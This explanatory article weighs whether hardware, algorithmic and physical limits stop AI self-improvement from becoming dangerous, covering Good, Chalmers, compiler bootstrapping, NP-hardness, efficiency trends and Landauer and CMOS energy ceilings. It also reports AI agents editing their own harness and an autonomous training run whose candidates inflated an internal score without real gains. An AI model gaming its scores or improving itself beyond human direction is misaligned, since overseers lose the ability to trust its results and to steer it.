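# Hardware limits on AI self-improvement, and whether fast but bounded gains are enough for danger

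## Self-improving AI and the question of limits

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to build a better AI system, which in turn helps to build the next. Writers on AI have discussed it for some sixty years, partly out of fear that AI could far surpass human ability before people had worked out how to respond. A common objection is that the process has to end somewhere, because a given set of chips can do only so much arithmetic per second. People disagree about whether that limit removes the danger.

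### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea that AI could improve itself in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, both end the quotation there. The fuller version, in a book passage on Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough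 to tell people how to keep it under control.

Irving John Good guessed that computers would come to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, and that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still need to do a great many things in parallel (*All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, organism.earth). He also forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not.

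The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in a form that exposes its weak points. In his version, the first system more intelligent than any human exceeds its creator by a margin δ. If each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough rounds will produce superintelligence, which he pictures as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis might be false. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Gains that keep halving in that way compound to only about 21%,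 however many generations follow. But the thesis need not hold forever. Chalmers points out that a limited number of steps, say a hundred, is enough if a hundred increases of δ add up to superintelligence.

Some years before Chalmers wrote, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had coined the term "seed AI" for a program built to start such a chain. The term is usually defined, as in LessWrong's *Seed AI*, as a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, from a modest start to human level and perhaps beyond. Yudkowsky's own account was more gradual, with human programmers doing nearly all the work in the early stages. For him, a seed AI was distinctive because it would improve the very thing doing the improving, whereas human culture has grown at an accelerating pace on brains that stayed roughly the same. The hardware objection applies most directly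 to a seed AI, since a program that can change only its own code is limited to the machine it already has.

### What today's systems improve

Current AI systems do not match that picture. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." AI systems already do part of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals.

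Gains can come from any part of that work, including the training code, the program that turns data into a working model. With each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These are Anthropic's own figures for a small test with a fixed goal, so they do not show that a full-scale training run could be sped up 52-fold.

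Model design is another part. The Transformer, the architecture under all current frontier models, was an advance of this kind, and Anthropic observes that ideas of that size arrive years apart. Data is also a part, and models now generate some of their own training material. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system that went further. Over several weeks, A-Evolve-Training ran all of the post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, for a 30-billion-parameter model. People set the objective and the space of options in advance. The system then proposed changes to data and recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no person in the loop. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87.

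A system can also improve the software around a model, which engineers call the harness. It includes the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent. An agent can edit its own harness directly, which Chen and colleagues call the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. These edits don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Finally, a system could improve its hardware. Yampolskiy argues that a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has runs better but is no better at improving itself. For the change to count as recursive improvement, the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) also treats hardware as one level of self-improvement, alongside learning, code and goals.

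*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the "self" in self-improvement as the whole research and development system rather than one program. That system includes the processes that evaluate, train and deploy each successor, and people may play a large part in it. The model includes a delay because a better AI system does not speed up research until somebody puts it to work. The generation time is the time one full round takes, from an AI system to its improved successor.

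### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a number, and write the rate per second as FLOP/s. The numbers are large enough that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Three OOMs is a factor of 1,000.

Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so that it supplies 10²¹ FLOP in 10⁶ seconds (a little under twelve days), and a training program needs all of that to bring a model up to a certain test score. Someone then rewrites the program so that it reaches the same score with 10²⁰ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so the rewrite has raised algorithmic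 efficiency by one order of magnitude. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the old program's efficiency is set to 1, the new program's is 10, and the same twelve days now supply 10²² FLOP of effective compute. Adding nine more machines running the old program would have produced the same increase.

Real gains of this sort have been large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms account for all of that gain, which is just under three orders of magnitude. The measure is narrow because it tracks only how well a model predicts text, at one modest level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller accounting would also consider what models can do with their training and whether the savings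 depend on scale.

A ceiling is a level that a quantity cannot pass under stated conditions. In the example, the machine's rate has a ceiling of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by construction. The ceiling on algorithmic efficiency is much harder to determine, and a ceiling on ability is different from both.

### Recursive, accelerating, unbounded

The claim that AI will "run away" can mean that its improvement is recursive, accelerating, or unbounded. These are separate claims, and improvement can be recursive without being accelerating or unbounded.

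Improvement is recursive when the product of one round helps to carry out the next, but recursion alone does not guarantee large gains. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might gain 20% and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. He does not count this as recursive self-improvement, a term he reserves for systems that get "better at getting better". His definition includes acceleration, which is one way that claims about recursion and claims about acceleration get confused. Turchin and Denkenberger hold that even non-recursive self-improvement, with diminishing returns at every level, could produce a mild form of superintelligence.

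Cunningham and colleagues give an exact test for whether growth would accelerate by itself. The test holds outside inputs such as human labour and training compute fixed, and measures how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the pace at which new improvements arrive, counting every route by which better algorithms help research. If the pace rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth fades. Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. For self-sustaining acceleration, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimate the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, AI progress does speed up AI research, but not yet by enough for growth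 to accelerate unaided. They stress that the figure is very uncertain, and think it has been rising.

Passing that test today would not mean passing it for ever, because the strength of the loop can fall as some input runs short. Unbounded improvement is therefore a further claim: that no ceiling stops the process at all. Chen and colleagues write that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are "different claims", and that internal revision licenses only the first. They rest this on a single formal result, which holds under its own modelling assumptions, though the distinction in meaning would stand without it. (Their phrase "bounded self-refinement" has to do with something else. It describes improvement against a fixed outside standard of what counts as better, whatever the hardware.)

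The word "singularity" has the same trouble. Chalmers separates three uses:

- In the loose sense, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences.
- In the moderate sense, which he adopts, it means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity.
- In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence do go to infinity, as they would if growth were singular, passing every finite level before a fixed date.

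He grants that if current physics is right, the process behind the strict sense cannot continue indefinitely.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers uses it for a rapid increase to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one, which doesn't require infinite intelligence. This wider meaning is closer to that of Good, who wrote of human intelligence being left far behind. In this sense, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement, with or without an upper limit.

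### The objection from finite hardware

The objection runs in four steps:

1. Every program runs on finite hardware, which performs a finite number of operations per second.
2. So an AI that rewrites its own code can make only finite gains.
3. So self-improvement cannot run away.
4. So the danger is imaginary.

The argument moves from machines to programs, then to growth over time, and finally to harm. Some people who take recursive self-improvement seriously do not dispute the early steps. Yampolskiy, for example, grants that an upper bound may limit any self-improving software to a finite number of significant rewrites.

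The reply is that the second step is right but the last is wrong, because gains are dangerous if they are large enough and come faster than people can respond.

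## What rewriting code can gain on a fixed machine

In a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang considered the case where the hardware stays the same and only the code can change. He argued against the idea of "programs designing better and better versions of themselves without end", as Olsen puts it in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. One of Chiang's examples is a compiler that compiles itself.

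A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a chip runs. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces very fast machine code. She first has to translate it with her old compiler, which produces slow code, so the new compiler runs slowly. She then runs the new compiler on its own source code and gets a second copy, which makes the same translations but runs fast. Repeating the step with the second copy produces an identical copy, with no further gain in speed, because the compiler still translates its source code into the same machine code.

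Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) had already considered a more complicated case, in which a compiler knows more optimisations than it has time to try. A faster copy could try more of them and produce a still faster copy. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, the total goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. His follow-up, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares the self-optimising compiler to someone on a salary of $100,000 who buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. The bond raises their income once, but their wealth would compound only if they kept reinvesting the interest.

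The compiler argument is sound, but it covers only programs that must keep computing exactly the same thing. An AI that rewrites its own code can also change how it learns or solves problems, which a compiler is not allowed to do. The possible gains from these two kinds of rewriting differ greatly.

### Removing waste

A training program that runs for 100 hours on a given chip might spend 90 of them on matrix arithmetic, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers that makes up most of the work in a neural network. If the chip works at 60% of its peak rate during those hours, the same arithmetic would take 90 × 0.6 = 54 hours at the full peak rate. Even if perfect tuning also eliminated the other 10 hours, the run would still take 54 hours, so the program can speed up by a factor of at most 100/54, or about 1.85. If the other 10 hours stay as they are, the factor is 100/64, or about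 1.56.

In general, if a program spends a share p of its time on necessary arithmetic and runs that arithmetic at a fraction u of the chip's peak, tuning can speed it up by at most 1/(p × u). Code that starts at 5% of peak has room for a factor of 20 or more, and code that starts at 90% has almost none. (Less precise numbers can raise the rate as well, since many chips handle them faster, but then the program no longer does the same arithmetic.)

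AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this sort of tuning automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other code. Language models then propose changes. AlphaEvolve compiles and scores each new version, and adds only the best correct programs to the pool that the next proposals start from. It also keeps some variety in the pool so the search does not settle too early on one design.

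In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues applied the system of that name to a kernel, a small routine that does the innermost arithmetic, in the training code for Google's Gemini models. Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so this was a small case of recursion. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. A 23% speed-up saves a little under a fifth of the kernel's own time, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the run. A 1% saving on a three-month run is about a day.

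The speed-ups on Anthropic's training-code task were much larger, rising from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. This is compatible with the cap of 1.85 in the example above because the cap depends on the starting code. If the whole gain came from removing waste, the original program used at most 1/52, or about 2%, of what the machine could do.

The two results are separate attempts at the same kind of problem. The second did not start from the code the first produced, so they are not successive rounds of self-improvement. The roughly 17-fold rise over eleven months was in the models' skill at finding waste. This is evidence that AI systems have become good at this work, and quick at it by human standards, though the human figure is the time taken to reach a modest target, not the most a person could achieve.

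### Doing fewer operations

The cap on tuning applies only while the amount of arithmetic stays the same, so an algorithm that needs fewer operations can exceed it. Matrix multiplication is the best-studied case. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 38 cases and improved on it in 14.

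Removing one multiplication out of 49 saves only about 2%, but the saving compounds when a program treats a large grid as a 4×4 arrangement of smaller blocks and divides each block in the same way. The number of multiplications for an N×N grid then grows roughly as N to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. A grid with 16,384 rows divides in this way seven times, and (48/49)⁷ is about 0.87, so the new method needs about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. That saving is useful, but it took 56 years to find and doesn't account for the extra additions and the movement of data.

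Mathematicians also ask how low the exponent can go for very large grids. It cannot fall below 2, because a program has to read all N² entries, and known methods have brought it down to about 2.37. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to rewrite a program that searches for better bounds. Each version ran for about five hours on a single graphics processor, and later versions could start from the best solution their parent had found. The researchers then checked the resulting bound in exact arithmetic. These results don't make today's chips faster, because the methods behind such bounds have overheads so large that they would save time only on grids far bigger than any computer could hold. Computer scientists call them "galactic" algorithms, and *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum essay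 on how quickly an AI could improve itself, cites them as a reason the best algorithm in theory may be useless in practice.

For some tasks, a proof shows that no algorithm can do much better than the best known ones. The standard example is sorting by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. A program that learns about the order only through comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) of them in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million. Even a far more intelligent programmer could not reduce that worst-case number by more than about 2.5%.

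That bound applies only to sorting by comparison. If the items are whole numbers with few digits, a program can sort them by dropping them into bins by digit, without comparing any two of them. A lower bound holds only for a stated task and set of permitted steps, and a program can sometimes get round it by changing either. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that computer scientists know the true limit for only a few tasks. Nobody has a bound like the one for sorting that applies to training a model that can do research.

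### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Some critics of runaway self-improvement argue that an AI trying to improve itself will keep meeting NP-hard problems, and that if these have no fast solution, more intelligence will soon stop helping. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast exact method, although nobody has proved it. Laying out a circuit involves variants of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Deciding which values can share the same memory is a form of graph colouring. Both the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring are NP-hard.

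A problem can be NP-hard and still leave enormous room for better code. A round trip through 25 cities has about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, and a machine that checked 10¹⁵ of them per second would need about ten years. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that works out each partial route once and reuses the answer. For 25 cities it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, which the same machine could do in well under a thousandth of a second. That is a gain of 13 orders of magnitude on fixed hardware. But the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities. At 100 cities the method needs about 10³⁴ steps, which would take the machine hundreds of billions of years.

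In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy infers from the theory that some classes of problem will only ever be approximately solvable, and that any better solutions to them will then come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The first claim is plausible if the common belief about NP-hard problems is correct, but the second does not follow, because better methods can also improve approximate solutions.

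Approximate answers are also usually enough. In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a fast method that always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct. Practical engineering problems also often have a regular structure that makes them easier than the worst case. Chips and compilers improved for decades even though the underlying problems are NP-hard. The theory supports a narrower claim, that where current methods already come within a few percent of the best possible layout, even a perfect designer could gain only those few percent on that task. Larger gains would have to come from a different design.

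### Proofs that self-improvement must stop

Yampolskiy also gathers objections that don't depend on any particular task, several of which rest on theorems about what programs cannot do. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no test can decide for every possible program whether it has some non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent, so an AI that relied on such a system could not use it to certify that a successor using the same system reasons soundly.

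These results would matter to an AI that had to judge every possible program or prove every change correct. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that a self-improving system doesn't have to do either. It can analyse the particular programs it is working on, answer "don't know" where the analysis fails, and try something else. Yampolskiy himself accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem, but he thinks it would still be hard to tell whether a change that made a system better at chess and worse at poker was an improvement.

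Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical version that uses tests instead of proofs. A coding agent edits its own harness, then takes a coding test to find out whether the edit helped. The system keeps an archive of working versions and can branch from any of them, not only the best-scoring one. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages.

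The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, so these gains came from changes to the code around it. One change made the agent write several solutions and choose the best, which improves accuracy but takes longer to run. On a fixed machine, that leaves less time for other tasks.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an older system with similar freedom, soon stalled. It dates from around 1980 and used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a space war game. It could revise those rules and the rules it used to revise them. It became champion at the game without having played a human before. But Yudkowsky recounts that its changes led to too few further changes, and it stopped improving even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. He thinks this happened because it proposed changes either blindly or by simple procedures. Language models give current systems a much better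 source of proposals, but EURISKO shows that access to one's own code isn't enough for sustained improvement.

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that would rule out intentional self-improvement. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem X, but it modifies its own code and the modified program solves X. The original program made the modification, so the modification could count as part of the original program's solution. The original program could therefore solve X, which contradicts the first assumption. In Yampolskiy's informal version, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the agent it produces.

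The proof depends on what "can solve" means. If it covers everything a program could eventually do, including through its rewritten versions, the conclusion is true by definition and limits very little. Suppose a program begins with the brute-force search for the 25-city route, spends a day looking for a better way, and rewrites itself to use Held and Karp's method. By Yampolskiy's standard it has gained nothing, because the original would also have found the route after about ten years, but in practice the gain is large. If "can solve" instead means "can solve within an hour, as the code now stands", the contradiction disappears, because only the rewritten version can do that. So the argument does not limit speed, and it does not account for what the program learns from outside itself.

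Matt Mahoney's limit, which Yampolskiy also reports, is a more precise result of the same kind. Mahoney represents a goal as a function that scores a program's output after a given number of steps. He considers an endless series of programs, each of which writes the next and does better at the goal than the one before. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. Mahoney concludes that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program in the series grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

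A computer needs only the first program and the number n to reconstruct the nth program, because it can run the series forward and stop at the nth. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million rounds of self-improvement, the program contains at most about 20 bits more information than the original, plus a fixed overhead.

Algorithmic complexity takes no account of computing time, so a gain of twenty bits can matter more than Yampolskiy suggests when he concludes that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, and a computer can now play it without ever losing. A program that holds the full solution has hardly more algorithmic complexity than the rules of the game, because a computer could work out the solution from the rules if it had enough time. Yet the program beats any opponent who knows only the rules. Much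 of what a self-improving program would gain is likewise the stored result of long calculation. Mahoney's bound limits how much new information a sealed program can acquire, but it does not limit how quickly the program could come to use the information it has. A program that reads data or runs experiments is not sealed, so the bound does not apply to it.

Chen and colleagues distinguish recursive from unbounded improvement, and the formal result behind that distinction has a similar scope. Under its modelling assumptions, no finite amount of internal revision can move a system out of its current class of computability. That would take something like an oracle, an outside source of answers that no ordinary program could compute. No ordinary computer has one, and people do their own research without one.

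Hector Zenil's impossibility result comes closer to how developers build AI now. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, a language model that trains on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it has a lasting supply of outside information or some way of building symbolic models. A model's output leaves out some of the rare cases it learned, so a successor trained only on that output never sees them, and its own output will leave out more. Huang and colleagues found a related problem outside training. Language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse.

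This objection is stronger than Mahoney's or Yampolskiy's because it applies to a procedure that people actually use and predicts that the procedure will get worse. But it applies only to closed loops, where the model gets no outside information. When an AI rewrites code to run faster, the machine keeps supplying running times and test results for as long as it is on. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both depend on this kind of feedback.

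Outside checks matter even when a system has its own score to optimize. During the autonomous A-Evolve-Training run, candidates began to set records on the system's internal score, but their outside results did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and changed its search to treat a high internal score as a warning. Chen and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how much outside information a loop needs to keep improving. They add that none of the impossibility results limits what bounded self-improvement could achieve when people choose the direction.

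### How much efficiency has risen

The proofs don't establish how much better code can gain, so the history of algorithmic efficiency is a better guide to what is possible. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the term "software feedback loop" for AI that develops better AI software. It counts training algorithms, improvements made after training, and better ways of using compute at run time as software. Most long-run measurements of algorithmic efficiency cover only training.

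Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, review several such estimates. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold in seven years. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argues that this second figure is about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. These totals, together with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for matching GPT-2, imply the following average yearly gains.

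| What the estimate covers | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| Training language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200× | 2.0× |
| Matching GPT-2 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | 700× | 2.5× |

Efficiency that grows 2.5-fold a year rises 100-fold in about five years. Tuning could yield far less than that in the 100-hour example, so most of the gain must have come from changes of method. But none of these figures describes progress on a fixed machine. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and much of the measured efficiency gain depends on that growth.

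Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a small Transformer trained with modern methods. They removed or replaced one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the changes together yielded only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped. Even after allowing up to another 10-fold for untested innovations, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Over eleven years, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

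The missing gains appeared at larger scales. If an old method reaches some result with compute C, and a new method reaches it with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. For most of the components, f stayed roughly constant, but for some changes it grew with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C⁻ᵃ under the old method and as C⁻ᵇ under the new one, where b is larger than a. If we choose units of compute so that the two errors are equal at C = 1, then f(C) is C to the power 1 − a/b. If a/b is 0.8, every 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten, with no further improvement to either method.

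The gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, with Transformers depended on scale. In the experiments, it was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. An earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues, put too little into data, while the later "Chinchilla" rule increased both equally. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

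These factors are extrapolations over many orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest model had about 29 million parameters, so they could be well off. The widening gap between LSTMs and Transformers is more secure, because it appears within the range that the researchers tested. Because of this gap, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. If compute budgets grow but nobody invents anything, efficiency still rises relative to an LSTM but stays flat relative to a Transformer.

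On a fixed machine C does not grow, so an AI there can't repeat the part of past progress that came from larger compute budgets. It could still gain a lot from a new method, depending on the size of the machine. On a small one, all the field's discoveries between 2012 and 2023 together gave less than a 100-fold gain. On hardware at the 2023 frontier, the change from LSTMs to Transformers alone would have given an estimated 352-fold gain. Another discovery like that would matter much more in a data centre than on a desktop computer. Recognising it might also take large training runs. The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules, for example, were about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and diverged only at larger scales.

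## Physical limits of computation and how far away they are

An AI that rewrites only its own code can never do more arithmetic per second than its hardware allows. But people or AI systems can design better chips and build more of them. Physics would still limit how little heat a computer can give off, how fast a piece of matter can compute, and how much information fits in a given space. Current hardware is much closer to the heat limit than to the other two.

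### Heat and the Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Before the erasure, the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The laws of physics never merge two states of an isolated system into one, so the information about the old value must go elsewhere. If it moves to another bit, the computer has not really erased it. If it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

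Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, turns this into a limit on arithmetic. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

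Ordinary chips probably cannot close all of that gap, because a computer also has to be reliable. An energy barrier holds each stored bit in place, and the chance that random thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, and the bit stores nothing. Reducing that chance to one in 10¹⁵ takes a barrier of about 35 kT, or 50 times the Landauer minimum. Current chips lose most of this energy as heat each time they switch.

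Because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a colder computer needs less energy per erasure. On Earth this saves no energy overall, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into air at about 300 kelvin. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy used would be the same as for a room-temperature computer. In deep space, where the background temperature is about 3 kelvin, a computer could use 100 times less energy per erasure.

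### The limit of present chip technology

Nearly all current processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from transistors that switch electric charge on and off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS could become if engineers optimised it for energy. It considers operations on 4-bit numbers because lower precision takes less energy and some AI training can tolerate it.

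In their model, a chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during an operation, so the minimum is about 30 switches. A realistic chip also needs control circuits, so the researchers allowed for up to 3,000 switches. The energy needed to charge the wires depends on their length and the square of the voltage. Transistors have shrunk, but the charge that a centimetre of wire takes at a given voltage has hardly changed since at least 2007. Lowering the voltage would save a lot of energy, but below about 0.2 volts the current that leaks through the transistors starts to waste more energy than the lower voltage saves.

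Ho and colleagues drew thousands of combinations of values from the plausible range of each quantity. Their central estimate of the ceiling was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They compared this with the H100, a leading AI chip at the time, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If the energy needed for multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the ceiling for 16-bit work is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so anything from about 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising. Chips newer than the H100 have already achieved some of this improvement.

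The estimate is generous in one respect, since it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than thirty times the researchers' figure for a whole 16-bit operation. A program that moves a lot of data would therefore have a lower ceiling.

Under the same model, Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude looks too generous for chips that discard energy as they switch. With the most favourable numbers for transistors, and wires that use no energy, the model gives about 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per joule. An 8-bit operation would use four times as much energy, which lowers the rate to about 3 × 10¹⁷. That is a hundredth of Forethought's limit and would leave a gap of about 4.5 orders of magnitude.

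These energy limits could constrain computing in practice, but for now chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became very cheap, electricity would become the main expense, and the number of operations per joule would determine how much computing a budget could buy. A data centre with 100 megawatts of power and chips that perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule can perform at most 10²¹ FLOP/s, however many chips it has.

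The 200-fold ceiling applies to one family of designs. Ho and colleagues leave out chips that send signals by light, compute with continuous quantities, or do arithmetic inside the memory itself. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) notes that engineers have found ways around some earlier limits. He also warns that the difficulties new technologies run into may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet. So a replacement for CMOS might go well beyond 200-fold, but Landauer's formula alone isn't enough to work out how far.

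### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. A NOT operation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the output always reveals the input. An AND operation gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the operation loses the information about which pair it was.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that lose no information. Such a computer can be built from Toffoli gates, which have three inputs and three outputs. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because those two are unchanged, the gate can be run backwards. A reversible computer can work out an answer, copy it to separate memory,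 and then undo the steps that produced it, which clears its working memory without erasing any information.

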